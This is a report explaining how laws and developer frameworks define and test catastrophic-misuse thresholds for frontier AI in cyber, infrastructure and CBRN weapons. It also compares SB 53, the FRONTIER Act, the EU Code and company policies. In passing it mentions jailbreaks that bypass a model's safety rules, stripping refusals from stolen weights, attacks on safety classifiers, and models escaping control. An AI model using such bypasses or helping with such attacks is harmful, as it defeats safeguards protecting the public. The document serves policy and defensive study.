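# Catastrophic-misuse testing for frontier AI: how cyber, infrastructure and weapons thresholds are defined, measured and enforced

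## What a catastrophic-misuse threshold is

A catastrophic-misuse threshold is the point at which an AI model gives so much help to people planning mass harm that its developer should test it further, restrict it or hold it back. These thresholds apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. Catastrophic misuse occurs when people deliberately use such a model to cause mass casualties or damage on the scale of a billion dollars. The term excludes accidents and models that escape their developer's control, although the same company policies often cover both.

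Developers set these thresholds in advance because they cannot tell what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. Around the time of the UK's 2023 AI safety summit, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compared this to a car industry in which any new car might spontaneously acquire a dangerous power, such as supersonic speed. A carmaker in that position would want to know what to look for during testing and to decide beforehand what to do if such a power appeared.

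Misuse testing concentrates on three domains: cyberattacks, attacks on infrastructure such as power grids and water systems, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In each, a few people could harm a great many, and a shortage of skilled help may be holding them back. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a proposal from METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, uses biology as its example. Someone with enough expertise could probably build a dangerous bioweapon already, and the fear is that a model would make that expertise common. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, adds that such harms could be sudden and irreversible, which leaves little room for fixing a mistake after release.

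The domains also differ in ways that affect where a threshold should go. Attackers and defenders use the same cyber tools. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software can also help engineers patch it, so restricting the model hinders defenders too. Knowing how to turn a pathogen or a toxin into a weapon has fewer defensive uses, though the underlying biology is also used in drug discovery. Infrastructure is a target more than a skill. Breaking into a power company takes much the same techniques as breaking into a bank, but an attack that cuts off the power harms everyone who relies on it.

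### Uplift and the counterfactual baseline

Suppose forty people who have never made croissants each try once. All of them have cookbooks and a search engine, and twenty also have a chatbot. Fourteen of the twenty with the chatbot make croissants a bakery could sell, compared with eight of the twenty without it. The chatbot's uplift, meaning how much better people do with it than without it, is 70 percent minus 40 percent, or 30 percentage points. The 40 percent success rate without the chatbot is called the counterfactual baseline.

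A figure for uplift means little until someone has specified who the users are and what they had before. Pastry chefs would get almost no uplift from the chatbot, since they would have succeeded anyway. If the comparison group lost its cookbooks and search engine, so that only two in twenty succeeded, the uplift from the same chatbot would double to 60 points.

The first developer policy of this kind, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), measured the added risk of misuse against what people could get from search engines and textbooks. That leaves open what to do when the available tools and information change, particularly when a rival releases a similar model. The Frontier Model Forum describes two approaches. A developer can fix the baseline at a date, such as 2023, or measure only what its own model adds to everything now available, including other companies' models.

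Fixed and moving baselines both have drawbacks. A company that keeps its baseline at a fixed date may end up safeguarding an ability that anyone can get elsewhere without safeguards. A moving baseline can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep". If a policy tolerates 10 points of uplift and five successive models each add 6, no model crosses the threshold, but together they add 30 points. Anthropic sought a compromise in its 2023 policy. The baseline could move as defenses improved or dangerous information became more widely available, but the comparison excluded other companies' language models, to avoid a race to the bottom. A moving baseline does show a developer how much difference its release makes, but every developer can conclude at the same time that its own release adds little.

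### Scope, capability and harm thresholds

When someone reports that a model has "crossed the threshold", they may mean any of three things.

A scope threshold decides which models or companies a rule covers. It is usually based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training or on the company's revenue, because outsiders may be able to check those figures. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do or help someone do. Crossing it triggers safeguards, which are measures that lower the chance of misuse, such as refusals, monitoring, access limits, or protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy). A harm threshold is a legal threshold defined by outcomes, measured in deaths or dollars of damage.

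California's *SB 53* (2025), a law on frontier AI developers, contains all three kinds of threshold. Its scope threshold is 10²⁶ training operations, and developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties, including writing their own capability thresholds. The harm threshold underlying these rules is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

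A model can cross one of these thresholds without crossing the others. A very large model that is poor at biology might cross only the scope threshold. A small model with the right training data could cross a capability threshold while staying below the scope threshold, in which case the rule would not apply to it. Nobody can test a model directly against a harm threshold, because that would require causing the harm. Developers have to test for a capability instead and argue from the result to the harm it could cause.

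### From threat scenario to consequence

An imaginary model called Heron can illustrate the steps. Its developer used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train it, so California's law covers it. The developer has also published a safety framework, the policy in which a company states its capability thresholds, its tests and the safeguards that each threshold triggers.

Work on Heron's dangers began with a threat scenario, before Heron existed. Analysts can start from a disaster and ask how a model might help cause it, or start from a model's skills and ask where they could lead. The Frontier Model Forum says good threat modeling does both. Suppose the analysts settle on a moderately skilled criminal gang that wants to paralyze a chain of hospitals for ransom. The gang can get into an office computer but lacks the expertise to get from there to the systems that keep the hospitals running. That gap sets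 the capability threshold, which a model crosses if it can take such a gang the rest of the way through a reasonably well-defended network.

The testers start with the cheaper test, a rule-out test. It consists of tasks that any model with the dangerous capability could do, so failing it is evidence that the capability is absent. Heron passes, but this proves little, so the testers move on to a cyber range, a simulated computer network where they can safely watch a model attempt a multi-step attack. They use better prompts, extra tools, further training and a large computing budget to draw out the most Heron can do, a process called elicitation, because a determined attacker would do the same. Anthropic's 2023 policy counted whatever a model could do after additional work costing less than 1 percent of what its training cost. Heron reaches the end of the range in four of ten attempts.

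Someone then has to judge what four out of ten means. The score could overstate the danger, because the range may lack the security staff a real hospital might have, or understate it, because the testers had two weeks and a gang could take a year. One way to make this judgment more rigorous is to estimate expected harm, which is the number of attempts times the chance that each succeeds times the harm per success. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates this for attackers with and without AI and takes the difference. In an invented example, gangs that make 50 attempts a year, succeed in 2 percent of them and do $10 million of damage per success cause $10 million of expected harm a year. If Heron raises that to 100 attempts and a 5 percent success rate, expected harm rises to $50 million, and $40 million of that is due to Heron.

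The answer also depends on the release condition, which is whether the developer makes the model available internally, to selected partners, as a public service, or as weights that anyone can download. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a public service and lower for restricted access. The factor can exceed 1 for downloadable weights, because anyone with a copy can remove the model's safety training.

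Under most frameworks, a developer can still release a model that crosses the capability threshold if safeguards bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level. Heron's developer might train the model to refuse such requests, monitor its users, and limit the initial release to a few security firms that want to find holes in hospital networks before anyone else does. If the developer's own testers keep getting around the safeguards, the framework calls for delaying the release.

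If the developer releases Heron as it is under a purely voluntary framework, it has done little more than break a public promise. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must comply with the framework it published or face civil penalties, but the company wrote that framework itself. A government would need a different kind of law to bar the release outright. California's legislature passed such a bill in 2024, and five US senators proposed another.

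### The first frameworks and bills

The chain itself had been written down by the end of September 2023. Anthropic published its policy on September 19, committing to pause training or delay release whenever a model's capabilities advanced beyond the required safeguards. A week later METR listed the general elements of such a policy: limits on capability, protections, evaluation, a planned response, and some way for outsiders to check. OpenAI published a beta version of its own framework before the end of the year. METR did not expect such commitments to be enough, and in October it edited its page to make clear that it was not offering them as a substitute for regulation, as some readers had worried.

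On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required some AI companies to report to the federal government. The order described the models of concern by capability, such as substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or acquire CBRN weapons (Federal Register, 2023). In the meantime, it set the reporting threshold by computing power, at 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies above the threshold had to share the results of their red-team tests, in which testers play the attacker, but the reporting rule did not specify any result that would require a company to stop. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, along with dozens of others, in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025).

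In May 2024, sixteen companies from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Asia agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each undertook to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless mitigated, and in extreme cases not to develop or deploy a model at all. The text adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which has proved hard to do. The UK Government announced that 27 nations at the same summit had agreed to work on shared thresholds, including for models' help with biological and chemical weapons. The companies' commitments stayed voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds or set none. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twenty signatories by December 2025 and twelve published policies, nine of them with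 capability thresholds.

The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have set a legally binding threshold for models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have forbidden their release if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a CBRN weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. An early draft, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed, applied the counterfactual baseline by covering harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access" to the model. The later text instead excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

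Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to choosing models by their cost and computing power when a smaller, specialized model might be as dangerous or more so, and warned of a false sense of security. He is right that a scope threshold exempts small models regardless of what they can do. But his message blurs the bill's scope threshold with its test for release. The bill used computing power to decide which developers it covered, but whether they could release a model depended on the risk of critical harm. Newsom agreed with the bill's author that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. SB 53, which became law exactly a year after the veto, kept the 10²⁶ threshold but dropped the ban on risky releases.

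In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced a bipartisan federal bill that covered every step from defining a threshold to enforcing it. Under the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a new office in the Commerce Department would have designed a test for CBRN and cyber risks, and developers of models above 10²⁶ operations would have had to run it before release. The office would have had up to 90 days to review the results and could have prohibited deployment. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison, and failure to comply with the act would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill defined its baseline as what a person could do without a covered model, so the baseline would have included help from smaller models. The bill lapsed when that Congress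 ended about two weeks after its introduction.

All this concerned models that mostly did not exist yet. In 2023 Anthropic judged that Claude 2, its best model at the time, did not appear to pose a significant risk of catastrophe. By 2026 that was harder to assume in cyber, because public models had begun to complete simulated network attacks from start to finish. In June 2026 President Trump, who had scrapped Biden's reporting rule, signed his own executive order. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* describes a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, which decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The Romney bill had used nearly the same phrase for a scope threshold in computing power, but the 2026 order uses it for a secret capability threshold. Developers may give the government access to such a model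 30 days before release, but the order does not require it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points to gaps in coverage if major developers decline, while the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asks whether officials might use the review to extract concessions, which would make it mandatory in practice.

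## How laws define a catastrophe

Three US states, beginning with California, have written nearly the same definition of catastrophe into law. To count as catastrophic under California's SB 53 (2025), a risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, committing a cyberattack or one of several serious crimes with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

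A risk has to meet both conditions, though summaries of the law sometimes obscure this. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, lists the deaths and damage beside the help with weapons, so a reader could think that any one item is enough. If a model helped someone build a truck bomb that killed 200 people, the death toll would meet one condition, but the help would not meet the other because conventional explosives are not on the list.

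### How much harm, and how likely

Because the definition concerns a risk, it can apply before anyone is hurt. It covers a developer's training, storage and internal use of a model as well as its release, so an unreleased model that thieves might copy can pose a catastrophic risk. The risk must be foreseeable and material, which excludes dangers that a competent developer could not have anticipated and dangers that are negligible. SB 53 sets no probability threshold for either requirement. If a developer estimates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that its model will contribute to a mass poisoning, a dam engineer would find those odds alarming, but the company's lawyer might call them immaterial.

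The model must also "materially contribute" to the harm. It need not be the main cause, so a model that solved one hard step in a long plot could qualify, but one that only corrected spelling in the plotters' emails would not. SB 53 has no general test of whether the model made the difference, as the early draft of SB 1047 did, so a model could materially contribute to an attack that the attackers would have managed without it.

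SB 53 counts deaths and serious injuries together, and the total must exceed 50, so 51 serious injuries are enough even if everyone survives. The law does not define a serious injury, which could matter after a chemical release that sends hundreds of people to hospital for one night. It counts financial damage separately, so an attack that killed 40 people and did $900 million in damage would meet neither threshold.

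Property can be tangible or intangible, so destroyed data probably counts, as well as burned-out electrical transformers. A fall in a company's share price does not count, so a minor hack cannot qualify as a catastrophe just by setting off a stock-market panic. It is less clear whether lost business counts as damage to property or loss of it. An attack that closed a port for two weeks without breaking anything might cost billions, but most of that would be income the port's customers never earned.

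The words "single incident" exclude harm that accumulates across separate events. A thousand separate thefts of $2 million each total $2 billion, but each falls far below the threshold, whereas an expected-harm calculation would count them all. Malware that spreads by itself through a thousand companies looks more like a single incident, but SB 53 has no rule for deciding when related attacks count as one.

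### What the model has to do

For weapons, SB 53's test is "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing one. This excludes encyclopedia-level help, but it doesn't track uplift, which is how much the help adds to what a person could already do. A virologist could gain little from expert-level help, while a patient beginner might gain a great deal from a long series of answers below that level. President Biden's 2023 order was closer to uplift because it referred to non-experts, and it also covered acquiring a weapon. SB 53 mentions only creation and release, so it less clearly covers help with stealing a finished weapon.

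The wording on cyberattacks is narrower still. It covers them only when a model is "engaging in conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a condition that also applies to murder, assault, extortion and theft. Human-directed hacking therefore falls outside the definition. Suppose a gang uses the imaginary model Heron to get into a hospital chain's network. The gang reads each result, chooses the next target and gives the order to lock the machines. Even if 60 patients died, this clause would not cover the attack, because people directed Heron throughout, and nothing else on the list plainly fits. If the gang typed one instruction and left Heron to do the rest overnight, the same attack would probably qualify. The distinction is strange, since an attack can be more dangerous when skilled criminals supervise it closely.

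A wider reading has some support, but the clause's wording favors the narrower one. The legislature's findings mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among its concerns, and SB 53 directs courts to construe the law liberally. A court might also decide that a criminal's steering is not "meaningful oversight", a phrase that usually suggests someone responsible for keeping a system safe. But the clause also requires no meaningful human intervention, and a gang that picks the targets is plainly intervening. Liberal construction is more useful for interpreting vague words, such as "cyberattack", which SB 53 leaves undefined, than for overriding clear ones. An early explainer, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, summarizes this part of the definition as "autonomous crime", which fits the narrower reading.

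The remaining item, a model that evades its developer's or user's control, mostly concerns accidents. It would not obviously cover a case where a user has used prompts to bypass a model's safety rules, because the user has got around the developer's controls and the model is doing what the user wants.

SB 53 then excludes some risks, including those from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes risks from information that people can already find, in a substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). This counterfactual baseline leaves out rival models, as Anthropic's 2023 policy did, so a developer cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that another company's chatbot gives the same one. But the exclusion applies only to information, and a model that monitors a beginner's work and catches each mistake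 provides more than information, even if every fact it uses is already public.

### New York, Illinois and the federal bill

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the earlier text and adopted California's definition. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, whose definition is "virtually identical" to the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

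The New York and Illinois laws also have California's gap for human-directed hacking, and the case for reading the law to cover such hacking is weaker in these two states. New York's findings omit California's mention of hacking, and the Illinois law has no findings.

A federal bill from July 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would change this wording. Its sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in committee. The bill keeps the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and the single-incident requirement, but its weapons clause covers help with a "chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, or cyber weapon", with no condition about human oversight. The gang that steers Heron by hand could come under this definition if Heron helped it build or release a cyber weapon.

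The bill does not define a cyber weapon. Software that wrecks a power station's controls presumably is one, and ransomware probably is. A list of stolen passwords or a persuasive email asking an employee to reset a password probably is not, although intruders often need little more. A model could therefore be very useful to attackers without producing anything a court would call a weapon.

The FRONTIER Act also drops "expert-level" and covers "assistance that is not publicly available". This is closer to a counterfactual baseline, but read literally, it excludes any help from a model that is offered to the public. The sponsors evidently meant help that people cannot get elsewhere, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) inserts the word "otherwise". But unlike the bill's separate exclusion for public information, the clause makes no exception for other AI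 models. A developer could argue that its model adds no catastrophic risk because rival chatbots already offer the same help. If that argument succeeded, the moving baseline would return, along with its risk creep.

All four texts also define a "critical safety incident", a lower threshold that triggers a report to the authorities. In the three state laws, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, a condition the federal bill drops. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the bill's four triggers require no harm. The difference matters for misuse because thieves can remove a stolen model's refusals, and any injuries might come months later.

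### Europe's definition without a body count

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, instead lists types of risk without attaching a number of deaths or an amount of damage to any of them. Its Safety and Security chapter names four that signatories must consider: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

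For weapons and cyberattacks, the Code's examples are models that significantly lower the barriers to entry for malicious actors or significantly increase the impact they could have. Both examples describe uplift, the first to beginners and the second to people who are already capable. They apply no matter how closely a person directs the model. The cyber entry also mentions attacks on critical infrastructure. The American definitions never do, so an attack on a power grid qualifies under them only through the deaths or property damage it causes.

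Signatories also have to look beyond these four risks for others to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code lists features that make a risk more likely to be systemic, such as speed, irreversibility and the ability of a few people to do disproportionate harm. This makes the European definition broader and vaguer than the American ones. It depends heavily on the word "significantly" but gives no baseline for it. A developer and a regulator could agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it has significantly lowered the barriers, although this is something they could test.

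| | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | California's law is in force; the others take effect January 1, 2027 | Bill in House committee | Voluntary code under the AI Act |
| Harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same | No figure |
| CBRN weapons | Expert-level help with creation or release | Help with development or release that is not publicly available | Significantly lower barriers or greater impact, from design to use |
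| Human-directed hacking | Outside, on the plainest reading | Covered if the model helps with a "cyber weapon" and the help is not publicly available | Covered if it enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks |
| Cyberattack without human oversight | Covered | Covered | Covered if large-scale and sophisticated |
| Mass manipulation | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |
| Information available elsewhere | Excluded, unless the other source is a foundation model | Same | No exclusion in the definition |
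| Training compute | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption |
| Company size | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Tiers by revenue and AI spending | Some allowances for smaller firms |

### Which models and companies the rules cover

These definitions matter only for the models and companies that the laws cover. To determine coverage, New York and Illinois use California's thresholds of 10²⁶ training operations, including any later fine-tuning, and $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), most requirements of California's SB 53 apply only where both thresholds are met, and outside analysts estimated that only a few models were above the compute threshold in October 2025.

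Training compute is a crude measure with practical advantages. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, months before anyone could test the finished model. Outsiders can also make a reasonable estimate. SB 53 sets similar aims for any future definition, which should let developers tell early whether it covers them, be simple to apply, and allow others to verify the result.

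Revenue thresholds exist to spare small companies the cost of compliance, on the theory that the most dangerous models will come from firms that can afford to build them. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

The FRONTIER Act classifies developers by spending as well as revenue. A "large" developer is one that has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A start-up that earned $100 million a year and spent $3 billion on AI over three years would not face California's heavier duties but would count as "large" under the federal bill.

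Another House bill, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would measure computing power in dollars. Lieu's office says it would generally cover models that took at least $100 million of computing to develop, at companies with at least $500 million a year in AI revenue. New York's original act also had a $100 million threshold for computing costs before the state adopted California's version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A fixed dollar threshold exempts larger training runs each year, because the same amount of money buys more computing.

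The main objection to compute thresholds is that they become a worse measure of capability over time. Michelle Lopes Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, finds no strong technical basis for the 10²⁶ figure. No model on the market had crossed it when President Biden's order adopted it in 2023, and Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, projects about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law firm Orrick, in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), calls this prospect "scope creep".

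Dangerous models may meanwhile fall below the threshold. As training methods improve, developers can get the same ability from less computing power. They can also use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one and gives it much of the same ability with a fraction of the computing power. And newer reasoning models do much of their computing while answering questions, which a count of training operations does not include.

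Missing a dangerous model seems the more serious of these two errors. An unnecessary risk framework is a nuisance for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, but a dangerous model below the threshold can reach the public without any assessment that the law requires. Distillation is the clearest gap. Maldonado notes that New York's original act covered distilled models and that the amendments removed them. The amended act counts the computing a developer spends on modifying an earlier model, but a new, small model trained on a large one's answers is not obviously a modification of it. SB 53's whistleblower protections are broader than the rest of that law because they define catastrophic risk by reference to any foundation model, regardless of the computing used to train it. A safety employee at a frontier developer could therefore report a small model that the law's other provisions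 do not cover.

Maldonado proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI standards body, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. This definition would be hard to use as a complete replacement for a compute threshold, because someone has to test a model to find out whether it has a dangerous capability, and the scope threshold exists partly to decide who has to test. The EU avoids this problem by using both measures. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but the developer can rebut this by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Center could similarly set a low compute threshold for testing and base heavier duties on the results.

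It would also have to choose between two of Maldonado's aims, which are for the category to follow risk and to stay small. These aims conflict once dangerous abilities become common. A model that could help someone build a weapon in January can still do so in December, when twenty better models are on the market. A definition that compares each model with the most advanced ones, as the EU's does, could gradually stop covering the older model.

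Some jurisdictions can update their thresholds more easily than others. The European Commission can amend its thresholds itself. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the legislature would have to enact them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists which companies to cover among the choices California still faces in implementing SB 53. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If a breakthrough made it possible to build models with dangerous abilities using a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover them.

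### Why a harm threshold needs a capability threshold

A developer cannot test a new model against the 50-person threshold without causing the harm. Predicting the number of deaths is nearly as hard, because it depends on facts outside the model, such as whether anyone attempts an attack, how skilled they are, and whether a targeted hospital kept backups. The same model might lead to no deaths in a closely monitored service and hundreds if its weights were stolen. A year without a catastrophe would not show that a model is safe either, since a model with a 1-in-100 annual risk of causing one would most likely get through the year without doing so.

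The developer therefore needs a capability threshold as well, but the figure of 50 is little help in setting one. Making a pathogen that infects 51 people takes nearly the same ability as making one that infects 50,000, so a threshold for biology might be much the same if the statutory figure were 10 or 500. The figure matters more in cyber, where the harm depends on how many systems a model can break into, and which ones.

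SB 53 leaves capability thresholds to the companies, so two developers could get the same score on the same test and lawfully reach opposite conclusions about whether their models are dangerous. The FRONTIER Act also has developers identify their own thresholds, but a federal official would write minimum requirements for the frameworks that contain them.

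## How developers word their capability thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for models that could help people make biological weapons, but the thresholds differ on who those people are, what the help has to achieve, and which tools they already have.

OpenAI and Anthropic worked out their capability thresholds in voluntary frameworks, which they keep separate from the documents they write to comply with the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice in mind. OpenAI (2026) still calls its *Preparedness Framework*, first published in 2023, "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats, and leaves SB 53's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion to a separate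 compliance framework.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it gives novices, meaning people with a basic technical background in the subject, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can run the whole production process with laboratory equipment and no human involvement. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

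The baseline for High is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. A fixed date avoids risk creep, but testing against this one gets harder each year. A comparison group in 2026 has to work without chatbots, and even ordinary search engines now put AI-written answers at the top of the page.

Anthropic distinguishes known weapons from novel ones. A model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophe. OpenAI's High level concerns only creating the threat, while Anthropic's threshold also covers obtaining and using a weapon. Anthropic's threshold does not specify a baseline year.

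A model that crosses this threshold requires what Anthropic calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections. These include classifiers (separate models that screen conversations and block dangerous ones), exemptions for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find ways past the classifiers, and security against theft of the model's weights. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits to these protections regardless of what its competitors do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for attacking its own classifiers, after comparing it with nearly five months of paid attempts by outsiders.

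A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons if it can do the job of a leading specialist for a team trying to develop a weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19. The hypothetical team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs, but without AI better than the best models of 2023, it would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred such specialists. Anthropic adopted this wording in May 2026, replacing a March 2025 version that described help to state weapons programs with moderate resources.

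OpenAI's Critical level assumes a user who is already an expert, so a model that raised a capable team to expert level might cross Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons without reaching OpenAI's Critical level. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry respond to such a model with security strong enough to stop most operations by leading state hackers, but it commits itself only to protections "at least as strong" as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use.

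Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 covers all four types of CBRN weapon and concerns attackers with low to medium resources. OpenAI and Anthropic have thresholds for only two of the four types, biological and chemical, although their earlier policies also covered nuclear and radiological weapons.

### Cyberattacks

OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can do, without specifying whom it helps. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that stop attackers from operating on a larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. It reaches Critical if, given the right tools, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can invent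 and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal.

A model crosses Google DeepMind's cyber threshold if it gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without crossing this threshold.

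Suppose an imaginary model, Heron, can break into a reasonably well-defended company by itself. That capability is enough to meet the High threshold. Google DeepMind's wording also requires an estimate of how much harm would follow. Heron might add very little harm if ransomware gangs already break into more companies than they have people to negotiate with.

A model that never attacks anything alone could still do severe harm in total by making ten thousand mediocre hackers somewhat better, yet it might not reach OpenAI's High threshold. The threshold's wording refers to removing bottlenecks "including by" automating attacks, which could make automation a requirement or only an example. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique that finds the High threshold vague, treats automation as a requirement and warns that models may greatly strengthen human attackers before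 they automate anything.

Testers can use a cyber range to check a model against OpenAI's wording. As with a legal harm threshold, no test result alone can show that a model has crossed the threshold Google DeepMind describes, and the word "severe" leaves the company a lot of discretion when it estimates the harm.

| Threshold | Who is helped | To do what | Baseline | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
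| OpenAI, High (biological and chemical) | Novices with a basic technical background | Create a known threat | Tools available in 2021 | No deployment until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk |
| OpenAI, Critical (biological and chemical) | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or run the whole production process | Not stated | Safeguards during development too |
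| Anthropic, known weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential, and use it | Not stated | ASL-3 protections |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team with recent PhDs | Develop and use a new weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19 | Best AI models of 2023 | ASL-3 or stronger, over more kinds of use |
| OpenAI, High (cyber) | Not stated | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks | Not stated | As for High above |
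| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Nobody; the model works alone | Exploit unknown flaws in many critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack | Not stated | As for Critical above |
| Google DeepMind (cyber) | Not stated | Cause additional expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI | A reviewed argument for safety before release |

### Anthropic's missing cyber threshold

The table has no cyber row for Anthropic because its policy no longer includes a cyber category. The version in force from May 2025 said that models able to enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks could pose serious risks, but that the threshold and the safeguards were "not clear at present". Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the category without clarifying either.

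Anthropic (2026) says version 3.0 of its policy draws on more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. Earlier versions committed the company to keep the risk from its models acceptably low regardless of what other developers did. Its main stated reason for the new approach is that if a careful developer paused while competitors carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

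Competition does not explain the treatment of cyber very well, because it is just as much of a problem for biological weapons, and Anthropic kept those thresholds along with firm commitments about safeguards. Anthropic gave no reason specific to cyber in the policy's changelog. It had probably still not found a threshold it was happy with, although being hard to define is a strange reason to remove a risk when public models were about to start completing simulated network attacks.

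None of the four later versions restored the category. They revised the thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons, along with the rules on outside review and redaction. Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as current on December 2, 2026.

Anthropic does restrict cyber misuse by other means. Its compliance framework for California covers cyber offense. Its *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* extends its safeguards to new ways of breaking widely used encryption. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported on November 30 that the company was holding back a model while it strengthened safeguards against unauthorized hacking. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

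No cyber threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy required that delay. The policy lets Anthropic pause whenever it thinks best, and Anthropic chose to do so here. But an outsider who read the policy in October could not have predicted that decision, and could not use the policy to predict the next one.

### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

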